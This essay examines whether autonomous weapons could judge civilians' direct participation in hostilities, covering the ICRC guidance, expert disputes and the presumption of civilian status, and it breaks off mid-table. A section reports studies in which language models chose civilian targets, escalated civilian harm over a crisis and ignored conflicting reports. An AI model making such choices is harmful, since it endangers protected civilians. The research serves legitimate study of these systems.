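# Can autonomous weapons judge direct participation in hostilities?

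## When a civilian may lawfully be attacked

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. One of its basic principles, distinction, requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, which roughly means joining in the fighting, but only for as long as they do so.

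In 2004 a group of legal experts discussed a case that shows how hard this rule can be to apply. Troops have taken cover in a building, and a civilian woman repeatedly looks inside to show the attacking enemy where they are. A soldier in the building would see only a woman who looks in, goes away and comes back, and who might be searching for a relative. He may lawfully shoot her if she is marking his position for enemy fire, but otherwise he must not attack her.

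The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign group Human Rights Watch argue that a weapon that selects its own targets could not judge whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities, and they have pressed the point in talks between states in Geneva. Whether they are right depends first on what that judgement involves, and lawyers do not fully agree on that.

### The rule and the 2009 guidance

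Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Additional Protocol II has the same wording for civil wars, and the rule is also customary law, so it binds states that have joined neither treaty. While civilians participate directly, the enemy may target them as if they were combatants. A commander who attacks something nearby also need not count their deaths among the civilian losses he must weigh against the military gain.

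Neither treaty defines direct participation. The ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation with an international mandate to promote understanding of IHL, set out to define it with the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. They held five meetings in The Hague and Geneva between 2003 and 2008. At each, 40 to 50 lawyers from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations spoke for themselves, not their employers.

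Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who ran the process from 2004, wrote up the outcome in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which contains ten recommendations and a long commentary. In the foreword, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, stressed that the views were the ICRC's alone and that the document was not legally binding. Only states can make binding law, through treaties or through practice they follow out of a sense of legal obligation.

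### Three criteria

Under the Guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three criteria at once: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or military capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that are protected from attack. The harm need not occur. Military harm can be nonviolent, so wiretapping the enemy's high command and clearing mines the enemy laid both meet the threshold. Cutting off electricity does not meet it if there is no military effect, and neither does refusing to act as an informant, whatever the reason.

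Under Melzer's standard, direct causation means that the act must bring about the harm "in one causal step". Taken alone, this would exclude most of the people behind a drone strike, such as those who illuminate the target or relay the orders, because they do not fire the missile. An act therefore also qualifies if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. Whether the act was indispensable does not matter. A civilian who cooks for the troops is not participating directly, even right beside the fighting, although an army cannot fight without food. A civilian who serves as one of several lookouts at an ambush is participating directly, even if the ambush would have worked without him.

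Belligerent nexus requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another. This depends on the act's objective purpose, and private motives are irrelevant because, as Melzer reports, the experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably work out motives when they have a split second to decide. A civilian whom fighters force to take part can therefore lose protection, and so can a child. There are narrow exceptions, such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb, who keeps his protection.

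Melzer often pairs nearly identical examples. A civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front line is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, because the delivery is part of combat already under way. A civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is not, because the cargo is still too far from use in any specific operation. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but an attacker who strikes it on the way to the port must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm.

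The same distinction applies at an airfield. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in an area of hostilities is direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, the crew will choose the target only in flight and the battlefield is far away. Moving bombs to an aircraft that will carry them to another storehouse for unspecified later use is not, though the loading would look much the same to an observer.

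Whether an act has a belligerent nexus also depends on its purpose. Refugees who crowd a road may delay an army as effectively as a barricade, but their flight has no belligerent nexus. Civilians who block the road so that insurgents can withdraw ahead of government troops do meet the criterion. Stealing military equipment for private use is an ordinary crime, but according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, a civilian who takes weapons from a base to help the enemy is participating directly. Civilians who use force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering are defending themselves. Melzer points out that if they lost their protection for doing so, the law would legitimise the attack they were resisting.

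### When participation begins and ends

A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as the participation lasts, so when an act begins and ends matters as much as its nature. Melzer counts preparation for a specific hostile act as participation, but not building up a general capacity to fight. The journey to the place of attack counts from the moment the person sets out for that operation. The return counts until the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to other activities. A cyberattack or the use of a remotely controlled weapon may involve no journey, in which case the civilian loses protection only during the act and its immediate preparation.

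Different rules apply to members of organised armed groups. A state's soldiers are the people it has enrolled, and the enemy may attack them at any time, whatever their job. Insurgent groups rarely keep formal rolls or wear consistent uniforms, so Melzer defines membership by what a person does. Someone whose lasting role in the group is to prepare, carry out or command hostile acts has a "continuous combat function" and is no longer a civilian. The enemy may attack him between operations as well as during them. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless their role also includes direct participation.

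A uniform or certain weapons may indicate that a person has a combat function. Repeated participation may also indicate this, if the circumstances point to a lasting role rather than a series of one-off decisions. A fighter can leave the group without announcing it, by staying away for good or by moving permanently into political or administrative work. An attacker therefore has to consider both what a person is doing and whether the person has a combat function, and in case of doubt must presume that the person is protected from attack.

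### Objections from inside the process

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, took part in the meetings and presented one of the main papers discussed. He withdrew his name after reading the final draft, and so many other experts did the same that the ICRC published the text without listing any participants. In a 2010 critique in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schmitt granted that most of the experts saw the three criteria as a fair general statement of what they agreed on. He objected that the details repeatedly gave humanity too much weight against military necessity, and that states which expect to fight wars would not accept them.

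Schmitt objects to the requirement that harm follow in a single causal step, which he says nobody at the meetings had proposed. Suppose a civilian reports the movements of some troops, analysts study the report, and planners later decide whether and when to strike. Schmitt thinks the civilian has surely taken a direct part, even though several steps lie between the report and the attack. He and Melzer may disagree less here than the wording suggests, since Melzer counts passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an integral part of an operation, and Schmitt allows that the phrase may just be poorly drafted.

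Melzer and Schmitt disagree about whether bomb-making counts as direct participation. Melzer treats assembling an improvised explosive device in a workshop as building capacity, like work in a munitions factory, although he records that the experts were divided. Schmitt compares the bomb-maker to a lookout, because insurgents will probably use the device soon and close by, even if nobody has yet chosen the time and place of the attack.

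Voluntary human shields caused even more controversy. Melzer accepts that civilians who physically obstruct soldiers in a street battle can be participating directly. He argues that civilians who gather around a target to deter an air strike usually are not, because the bombs can still reach it and the obstacle is only legal. Schmitt replies that a legal obstacle is often more effective than a physical one, and that the law should not reward people for exploiting it. He wants commanders to be able to leave the shields out of the calculation of civilian harm, though he does not want armies to aim at them. Melzer reasons instead that shields can pose a legal obstacle only because everyone already regards them as protected civilians.

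Schmitt also objects that the continuous combat function criterion treats regular armies and armed groups unequally. Under it, an enemy may attack a regular army's cook at any time, but may attack an armed group's cook only if he takes up arms, even when he clearly belongs to the group. Schmitt also questions how an attacker could know whether a man who fought in a past engagement was a standing member or an occasional volunteer.

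Under the Guidance, a civilian who fights now and then regains protection each time he goes home, a result popularly called the "revolving door". Schmitt argues that this makes no military sense. A man who plants roadside bombs may be long gone when they explode, so the best chance of stopping him is to find his hideout, where the Guidance would protect him. Schmitt would keep such a person targetable until he clearly opts out, through a long period of inactivity or an affirmative act of withdrawal. In Schmitt's view, that person bears the risk that the enemy won't notice he has stopped, because he had no right to fight in the first place.

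Melzer had defended the revolving door in the Guidance as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of IHL. He argues that no one can reliably predict what a civilian will do next, even one who has participated repeatedly. Soldiers cannot tell which people doing nothing hostile have fought often and mean to fight again, and attacks based on such guesses would hit the wrong people. He concedes that this protection makes operations harder for armed forces, but it applies only to people who fight sporadically and outside any organisation. An insurgent with a continuous combat function can lawfully be attacked even at home.

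That limit resolves Schmitt's example of the bomber if the man belongs to an organised group. The factual difficulty remains, because a patrol that recognises someone from last month's firefight may be unable to tell whether he is a member or a volunteer. But Schmitt's own rule has a similar problem, since the patrol may be equally unable to tell whether the man has given up fighting. The two lawyers disagree mostly about who should bear the risk of a mistake when nobody on the spot knows the facts.

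### Two readings of one rule

The disagreement continues. *Crowdsourced War*, a November 2025 article by Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera in the *New York University Law Review*, describes a spectrum of interpretations. The ICRC's Guidance is at the narrow end, and the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* and the scholarship behind it are at the broad end. For international conflicts, the article traces the differences to four questions.

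| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the act be to the harm? | One causal step, or an integral part of a specific operation | Can reach training, logistics, or giving a fighter food and a safe house |
| When is a bomb-planter participating? | From setting out to plant the bomb until the return | From planning and buying materials, possibly until some time after the attack |
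| Does a repeat participant regain protection between acts? | Yes | No |
| How does a participant stop? | By ending the act | By a visible, affirmative break |

The Israeli Supreme Court took an intermediate position in 2006. It held that a civilian who takes part in hostilities sporadically regains protection afterwards, but one who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them does not, because each rest is only preparation for the next act.

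The choice of reading greatly affects who may be attacked and for how long. Hathaway and colleagues estimate that, for a civilian who plants a bomb, the broad view of timing alone can extend the period of vulnerability from hours to weeks. They are most concerned about civilians who report threats through phone apps. On 22 October 2022, several civilians in southern Ukraine pointed their phones at a low-flying Russian cruise missile and pressed a button in an app called ePPO. Air defence stations received the missile's position and course within seconds, and the military shot it down. Lawyers developed the broad reading after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with insurgents and their roadside bombs in mind. Hathaway and colleagues warn that applying it to Ukraine could make immense numbers of app users lawful targets, and they urge the United States and other states to reconsider it.

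Programmers would have to settle these questions before writing the test into software. Another of the article's examples is a taxi driver who occasionally carries fighters and weapons for an armed group. Suppose he did so last week, has an ordinary passenger today, and the weapon's information about both trips is certain. On the narrow reading, he is protected from attack again. On the broad reading, he may remain a lawful target until he takes clear steps to break with the group. A better sensor would not help, because the facts are not in dispute. The programmer would have to choose one reading, and that choice would apply wherever the weapon was used. Evaluators would have to choose too, because counting a system's errors requires a list of correct answers, and the correct answer for the taxi driver depends on the reading.

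### Weapons that select their own targets

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors measure signals such as heat, light, movement, shape, weight or sound. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the specific person or object that triggers the strike, and usually does not know exactly when or where it will happen.

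Such a weapon can be very simple and need not involve artificial intelligence. A landmine, for example, meets the definition. A missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen does not, nor does software that only helps people decide what to attack.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use these weapons against objects such as incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. These targets are military by nature, so their legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies used them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty.

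The ICRC sees the other limits loosening too. Militaries are using artificial intelligence in targeting, developing swarms and widening the range of targets, for instance with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. The ICRC wants states to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people directly, and argues that a ban would work best if it came before they were developed. The target profile of such a weapon would have to describe a human being. Where fighters dress like everyone else, it would also have to distinguish people taking a direct part in hostilities from those who are not.

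## Whether a machine can recognise direct participation

The argument that machines cannot make this judgement has three steps:

1. Whether an attacker may strike a civilian depends on the context and purpose of what the civilian is doing.
2. Sensors and target profiles do not capture context or purpose.
3. A weapon that relies on them will therefore strike people whom the law protects.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both make arguments of this kind. Human Rights Watch emphasises how people understand one another, while the ICRC emphasises the type of assessment the law requires.

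### Two versions of the argument

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Insurgents often wear no uniform and live among civilians, so soldiers have to identify them by their behaviour, and the two organisations doubted that sensors would be good enough for this. They also argued that telling a frightened civilian from an attacker requires working out what the person intends. One way to do that is to read the person's emotional state, which in their view only a being with emotions can do.

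In their example, a mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and hold his fire. A machine might detect one person running towards it and two others carrying weapons, and attack.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats the point about emotions, mainly in relation to policing. It argues that a police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, which helps the officer read the suspect's intentions, while a machine has no emotions from which to predict anyone else's. Human Rights Watch expected similar difficulties in war and thought it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret context about people as accurately as a person does. In March 2026, after the US Defense Department fell out with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous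 weapons, the organisation published a short commentary, *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It repeats that these weapons cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions but offers no new evidence.

The ICRC argues that deciding whether a person is protected takes highly contextual assessments of status, conduct, intent and causality, which nobody can reduce to numerical values in a target profile. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses his protection if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain. A camera could record the same actions in both cases. The ICRC adds that human movement and behaviour in war can combine in infinitely many ways, so no profile written in advance could cover them all. It accepts that these judgements are already complex for people.

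### How much does intention matter?

The Guidance requires less inference about a person's state of mind than either version suggests, because belligerent nexus depends on an act's objective purpose and not on private motives. Soldiers know the phrase "hostile intent" from their rules of engagement, but it is not a term of IHL, and the experts at the ICRC's meetings generally thought that using it to define direct participation would be confusing or even dangerous. The soldier has to ask whether the conduct, in the circumstances at that time and place, can reasonably be perceived as designed to support one party by harming another. He must judge this from the information reasonably available to him and base his conclusion on objectively verifiable facts.

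Melzer's main exception, besides the unwitting driver of the vehicle with the bomb, is the civilian whom fighters physically force to give them cover in close combat. That civilian is not really acting.

On this view, the ICRC's theft example is a little imprecise. Suppose insurgents pay a man to steal rifles for them. He acts for personal gain, but the theft is part of an effort to arm one side at the other's expense, so on Melzer's account it probably has a belligerent nexus. The nexus depends on where the rifles are going, which an observer might learn from an intercepted call or a waiting truck without knowing the thief's motives.

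The example of the mother and her children is an even weaker test of direct participation, because neither playing with a toy gun nor chasing a child harms anyone. A machine that could tell a toy from a rifle and understand what the mother was shouting would have good grounds to hold fire, whether or not it could recognise fear.

Still, somebody has to infer the purpose of an act from its circumstances, which Melzer admits can be very hard in practice. In many wars, it is difficult to tell whether the acts of gangsters and pirates are hostilities or ordinary crime. A riot may injure soldiers and help the enemy by tying up troops, yet it usually has no belligerent nexus, because the rioters mainly want to express dissatisfaction with the authorities. An observer needs to know a good deal about the conflict and the people in it to classify such events correctly. The law therefore does depend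 on context and purpose, though it mostly does not require reading minds.

### Does reading people take emotions?

People often predict one another by drawing on their own feelings, as Human Rights Watch assumes, but they also learn which signs tend to come before which actions. A poker player who has noticed that an opponent touches his ear when bluffing can spot a bluff without sharing the opponent's nervousness. A machine could in principle learn such patterns too. Testing is needed to find out whether it learns them well enough to be trusted with a weapon, because its lack of emotions does not settle the question.

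A stronger argument from Human Rights Watch, also about policing, is that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and may show fear or anxiety that it wrongly classifies as a threat. Software trained on recordings of people facing soldiers would then be unprepared for this behaviour. Civilians in a war zone would have had little chance to learn what the machine classifies as harmless.

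### What better AI would change

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement based on awareness of the situation. The division is useful because machines may be good at one and poor at another. In the case of the woman who keeps looking into a building where soldiers are hiding, observation means detecting her on camera, perhaps in poor light. Recognition means identifying an unarmed woman who looks in, leaves and returns. Judgement means deciding whether she is marking the soldiers' position or searching for a relative. Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, doubts machines' judgement far more than their observation and recognition.

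A simple target profile, such as a heat signature and a walking pace, does not even show whether a person is armed, so it may fail well before any judgement is needed. By contrast, the AI models of 2026 can describe a scene, follow speech in many languages and combine both with written intelligence reports. They learn from examples, so their developers do not write a rule for every gesture. The ICRC's objection that no one can put the assessment into a formula is therefore much stronger against a fixed profile than against such a model.

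The ICRC has a different objection to machine learning. It argues that using a weapon whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, which the law already forbids. Designers therefore have to choose between a fixed profile, which is fairly predictable but uses almost no context, and a model that uses a lot of context but is much harder to predict.

Suchman (2016), an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, raised a related difficulty in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. She argued that military rules always need interpreting in a specific situation, unlike the rules that a computer executes. The contrast is less sharp for AI that has learned from examples and can discuss how a rule applies to a case. But an AI that can discuss a rule may still apply it wrongly, so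 her demand for situational awareness still stands.

Some of the facts needed to judge direct participation cannot be observed at the scene. An ammunition truck bound for a port may look exactly like one bound for the front. Better cameras cannot help a machine tell them apart, and a soldier watching from the same spot could not tell either. A networked system might do better than the soldier if it has access to intelligence on the truck's destination. But a soldier at a checkpoint can stop the truck and question the driver, while a munition circling overhead can only strike or wait.

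The enemy will also try to deceive the weapon. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Fighters who discover which signs trigger a strike can avoid showing them, but civilians may continue to show some of them.

### The comparison with soldiers

Even if machines often misjudge people, armies might still be justified in using them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until a person's conduct becomes clear, where a frightened soldier might shoot. It also does not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin does not think the technology is ready, and he proposes using it for narrow missions alongside soldiers.

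Michael Schmitt made a similar point in a 2013 reply to the critics. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was descending to attack them. The ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. The case supports the claim that stress can make people misread good data. It is less relevant to judging direct participation, since altitude is the sort of fact that instruments measure well.

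Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer, also sees possible advantages in these weapons, but he attaches conditions. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he argues that someone must first establish parameters for comparing their performance in attacks with that of humans. The choice of parameters could decide the result, because it is much easier to outperform a private under fire at night than a team of analysts who have watched a house for a week.

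Reliability is also hard to express as a single percentage, as *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out in reply to critics who rely on the principle of distinction. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 civilians in a district are participating directly, and that a system classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the participants, but also about 50 of the 990 others. Roughly five out of six people it flagged would be legally protected from attack. The same accuracy would produce a very different list if most of the people present were fighting.

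Schmitt also replies that some battlefields contain no civilians. An army could use a weapon in an empty desert or far out at sea without endangering civilians, even if the weapon cannot recognise them, so that inability does not make it unlawful everywhere. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that the critics misunderstand the principle, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how militaries are developing and deploying them. The complaint about definitions is partly justified, because the ICRC's definition includes missile defences that nobody expects to judge human conduct. But the ICRC's objection to anti-personnel weapons would still apply under a narrower definition.

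The critics can accept much of this. Most autonomous weapons are already kept away from civilians, and the ICRC wants a treaty to require this. It does not claim that every use is unlawful, but it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which these weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. Even in a desert with no civilians, some enemy soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender, and recognising that they are protected is similarly difficult. Insurgents tend to fight in towns and villages, where soldiers most need to judge direct participation.

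Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate people's rights, sometimes egregiously, but argues that people, unlike machines, can understand and face the consequences of their actions. That may be a good reason to keep people in charge, but it does not show that they make fewer mistakes than machines.

### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems handle targeting law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as countries in a multi-turn crisis. Drinkall ran 90 simulations set in three regions and recorded how often the models chose civilian or dual-use targets and how much civilian harm they would tolerate.

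All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models also selected more harmful strikes as a crisis went on, with the average civilian casualty value per strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim that it predicts how systems adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. The simulations concerned a state's choice of targets, so no model had to decide whether a particular civilian was taking part in the fighting. They are evidence that some 2025 models would choose targets the law forbids, but not that the models were unable to recognise direct participation.

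Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a newer and broader test in *WARBENCH*. In January and February 2026 they gave nine models 136 written scenarios, based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. Three language models then graded the plans using checklists that military law experts had drawn up from the legal rules.

| Models tested | Plans complied where a legal limit applied | Limits correctly identified |
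|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% to 92.0% | 82.5% to 90.4% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% | 70.1% to 78.3% |
| Three small models run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% | 25.4% to 30.2% |

The two measures rise and fall together, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because the models failed to detect that a legal limit applied. Indiscriminate targeting of civilians made up 19% of the violations, less than disproportionate force (38%) or attacks on protected sites (27%). When five of the models reasoned explicitly before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the best reached 94.5%.

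The small models' weak results matter for weapons that must rely on onboard computers, for instance when the enemy jams the link to a larger computer. Compressing the models to save memory made their results even worse. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to decide.

Li and colleagues then removed or contradicted parts of the scenarios. They scored the resulting plans on tactical quality, such as the choice of targets and the timing, so these results do not measure legal compliance. The score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.52 when 60% was missing. When 40% of the information was contradicted, it scored 0.48. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one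 and ignore the other. This is a bad sign for judging direct participation, because the information is usually incomplete and often contradictory.

There are reasons to be cautious about the legal scores. The three models that did the grading were also among the nine tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they had the experts' checklists, in which lawyers had broken down the law, but only 71.1% of the time without them.

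One of the published answers comes close to addressing who may be attacked. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plan for a government force to reopen a road held by rebel militias, whose fighters include children. The plan ordered snipers to fire only at people operating a weapon that posed an imminent threat, and not at anyone merely carrying one. This order was stricter than the law on Melzer's account, under which fighters with a continuous combat function are lawful targets even when they are doing nothing hostile. But the plan also had the snipers shoot at fuel cans on vehicles parked beside a crowded maternity hospital, which Li and colleagues thought would probably cause mass civilian casualties.

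Neither study tests direct participation separately, and no published test appears to do so. Researchers could start with Melzer's pairs of nearly identical cases, such as the two ammunition trucks or the two bomb-loading crews. They could present each case to a system as video and intelligence reports rather than a tidy written summary, and compare its answers with those of soldiers given the same material and the same amount of time.

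*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the tests used to decide whether leading AI models are safe enough to sell leave out international law and military decision support. Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, argue that a good score on a static test is little evidence of how a model will perform in a targeting operation where people must check thousands of outputs in seconds. They want states to test the whole system, including the data, the operators and the pace of work. They report that US forces already used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

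## The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt

Soldiers often cannot tell what a person is doing, so the law also requires them to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. A machine that cannot tell a lookout from a worried relative might therefore still act lawfully if it held fire in all such cases.

### Two kinds of doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The article applies to wars between states. For civil wars, Melzer cites a commentary on the Protocols that states the same presumption.

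Read literally, Article 50(1) covers only doubt about whether someone is a civilian. A man in ordinary clothes near an insurgent position may be a fighter or a farmer, and if the attacker cannot tell which, the man counts as a civilian. The article does not mention doubt about whether a known civilian is taking part in the fighting, which may be the case with the woman who keeps looking into the soldiers' building.

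The Interpretive Guidance fills the gap by treating protection as the general rule for civilians and direct participation as an exception. Protection applies until the requirements of the exception are met, so an attacker who is unsure whether a civilian's conduct is direct participation must presume that it is not. The experts at the ICRC's meetings agreed on this, though they disagreed about much else. Melzer thinks the presumption applies even more strongly when the doubt is about whether someone has joined an armed group, because a member with a combat function loses protection for as long as he has that role.

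The general rule for soldiers is the opposite, because the enemy may attack them unless they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight. A system that mistakes a farmer for a fighter therefore no longer needs to detect a hostile act before striking him.

Despite the presumption, soldiers may still use force against a civilian who seriously endangers public security without clearly taking part in hostilities, but under the stricter standards of law enforcement and self-defence. They can also try to resolve the doubt. The US *Law of War Manual* suggests getting a visual identification from a surveillance aircraft, or giving a warning or an order to stop and watching how the person reacts. A weapon could do some of this if its designers equipped it to, but many munitions can only delay an attack for as long as their fuel lasts.

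### How much doubt is too much

Some doubt remains in almost every decision to attack. If the slightest doubt triggered the presumption, armies could hardly fight anywhere near civilians. Melzer therefore requires the attacker to have the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances, rather than the certainty a criminal court would need. What is reasonable depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

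The United Kingdom narrowed the presumption when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It stated, without defining "substantial", that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the article does not override the commander's duty to keep their troops safe.

Other states' military manuals vary in wording. Arthur van Coller, a South African law professor, compares them in a post for the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series on Articles of War, a West Point website. Most follow the treaty's "considered", while Spain's manual has "presumed" and Australia's gives the person "the benefit of the doubt". The treaty's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" for people because they expected a presumption to cause difficulties and wanted soldiers to understand the rule easily. Van Coller prefers "treated as", which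 describes how soldiers should behave. That wording would also suit a machine, since engineers can program behaviour without settling whether a machine can presume or consider anything. None of these wordings specifies how much certainty an attacker needs.

The United States, which never joined the Protocol, has changed its position the most. The first edition of its manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department's lawyers argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. The December 2016 edition kept that text. After academics and members of Congress objected, the department reversed its position in July 2023, in what appears to be the manual's latest revision. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the information available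 at the time indicates otherwise.

The new text still gives commanders wide discretion. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that they may attack "even if they have some doubt", if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. They must honestly and genuinely believe that the target is lawful, but no fixed standard of proof applies. Speculation is not enough, so a commander may not attack a man merely because he is of military age.

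The manual's list of relevant circumstances closely resembles Melzer's but adds the military advantage expected from the attack. This seems to allow a commander to act on weaker information when the target is more valuable. The manual also kept its broad definition of direct participation, which makes the presumption easier to overcome because more conduct counts as participation. The definition includes contributing "effectively and substantially" to an enemy's ability to sustain combat operations, and two members of Congress had called it a "global outlier".

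Several military lawyers disliked the change. Brian Cox, who used to advise US commanders, objects that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume a target is a civilian in case of doubt, but cannot say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue that the manual goes further than the treaty. As William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, summarises their point, the treaty's rule applies only once doubt has arisen, while under the manual soldiers start by regarding everyone around them as a civilian.

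Engineers can build a weapon that strikes nobody unless certain conditions are met, an approach that Nasu and Watts find too demanding for soldiers. A rule that applies only once doubt arises would be harder to program, because the weapon would have to detect when its own assessment is uncertain.

People have to carry out the checks that the manual requires. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, July 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and had developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

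### Programming a threshold

In 2013 Schmitt proposed that designers could program a threshold of doubt into an autonomous weapon. Many classifiers already produce a score that engineers read as a level of confidence, and engineers can easily make a weapon hold fire below a set score. The ICRC's objection to numerical values applies here too, because in the ICRC's view, deciding whether there are enough indications to justify an attack is a qualitative assessment.

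A simple calculation shows what choosing the number involves. Let *p* be the probability that a person is taking part in hostilities, *C* the harm of killing a protected civilian, and *B* the harm of letting a participant carry on. An attack has the lower expected harm if

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a participant, the threshold for attacking is 90% confidence that the person is a participant. The threshold falls if the suspected participant may be about to blow up a crowded market, because sparing them would be a much worse mistake. The law does not require commanders to make this calculation, and many people would refuse to assign a number to either mistake. But anyone who sets a threshold implicitly decides how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

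Melzer's account and the American one both make the required certainty depend on the circumstances, so a single threshold for every situation would not fit the law on either account. Schmitt's supporters could reply that software can adjust the threshold, for example by raising it near a school. The ICRC could answer that someone still has to judge how urgent the danger is and how bad a mistake would be, and that this is the qualitative assessment it had in mind. The ICRC has the better argument here, because setting a threshold requires a prior judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

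Thresholds can still be useful. A state may be stricter than the law requires, and designers can often demand more certainty than a soldier under fire could because, as Arkin argues, a robot need not protect itself. If they set the threshold very high, the main drawback should be that some participants escape. But this works only if the weapon's confidence is accurate.

A well-calibrated system is right in about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. A system that is well calibrated in testing may not be in a different town, where people dress differently or carry different tools. The ICRC notes that performance may also depend on the weather and the time of day. If the weapon's accuracy falls but its confidence scores do not, the confidence threshold will not stop it from firing.

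The system's categories may also leave out a possible explanation. Suppose its designers built it to classify anyone who repeatedly looks into a building as either a spotter or a passer-by. The woman does not behave like a passer-by, so it scores her as a spotter with 97% confidence. It has no category for someone searching for a relative, so its confidence doesn't fall to reflect that possibility, as it should. People overlook explanations too, though a soldier may sense that something doesn't fit and ask a colleague. The language models that Li and colleagues tested did not generally become more cautious when reports conflicted, which is when a threshold most depends on confidence falling.

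The data an autonomous weapon relies on can contain errors before the weapon is switched on. In the same series on the US manual, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham point out that armies increasingly rely on commercial satellites and software for the "available information" that the presumption depends on. They ask who is responsible for the accuracy of that information, and whether commanders can be expected to know how to question it. A confidence score calculated from corrupted data may look the same as one calculated from accurate data.

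### When few people are fighting

In the earlier example, with 10 participants among 1,000 civilians, most of the people flagged by a classifier that is right 95% of the time are protected. A hypothetical district of 1,000 people with twice as many participants, 20, and the same classifier helps show how much better the classifier would have to be.

| | Participants | Protected civilians |
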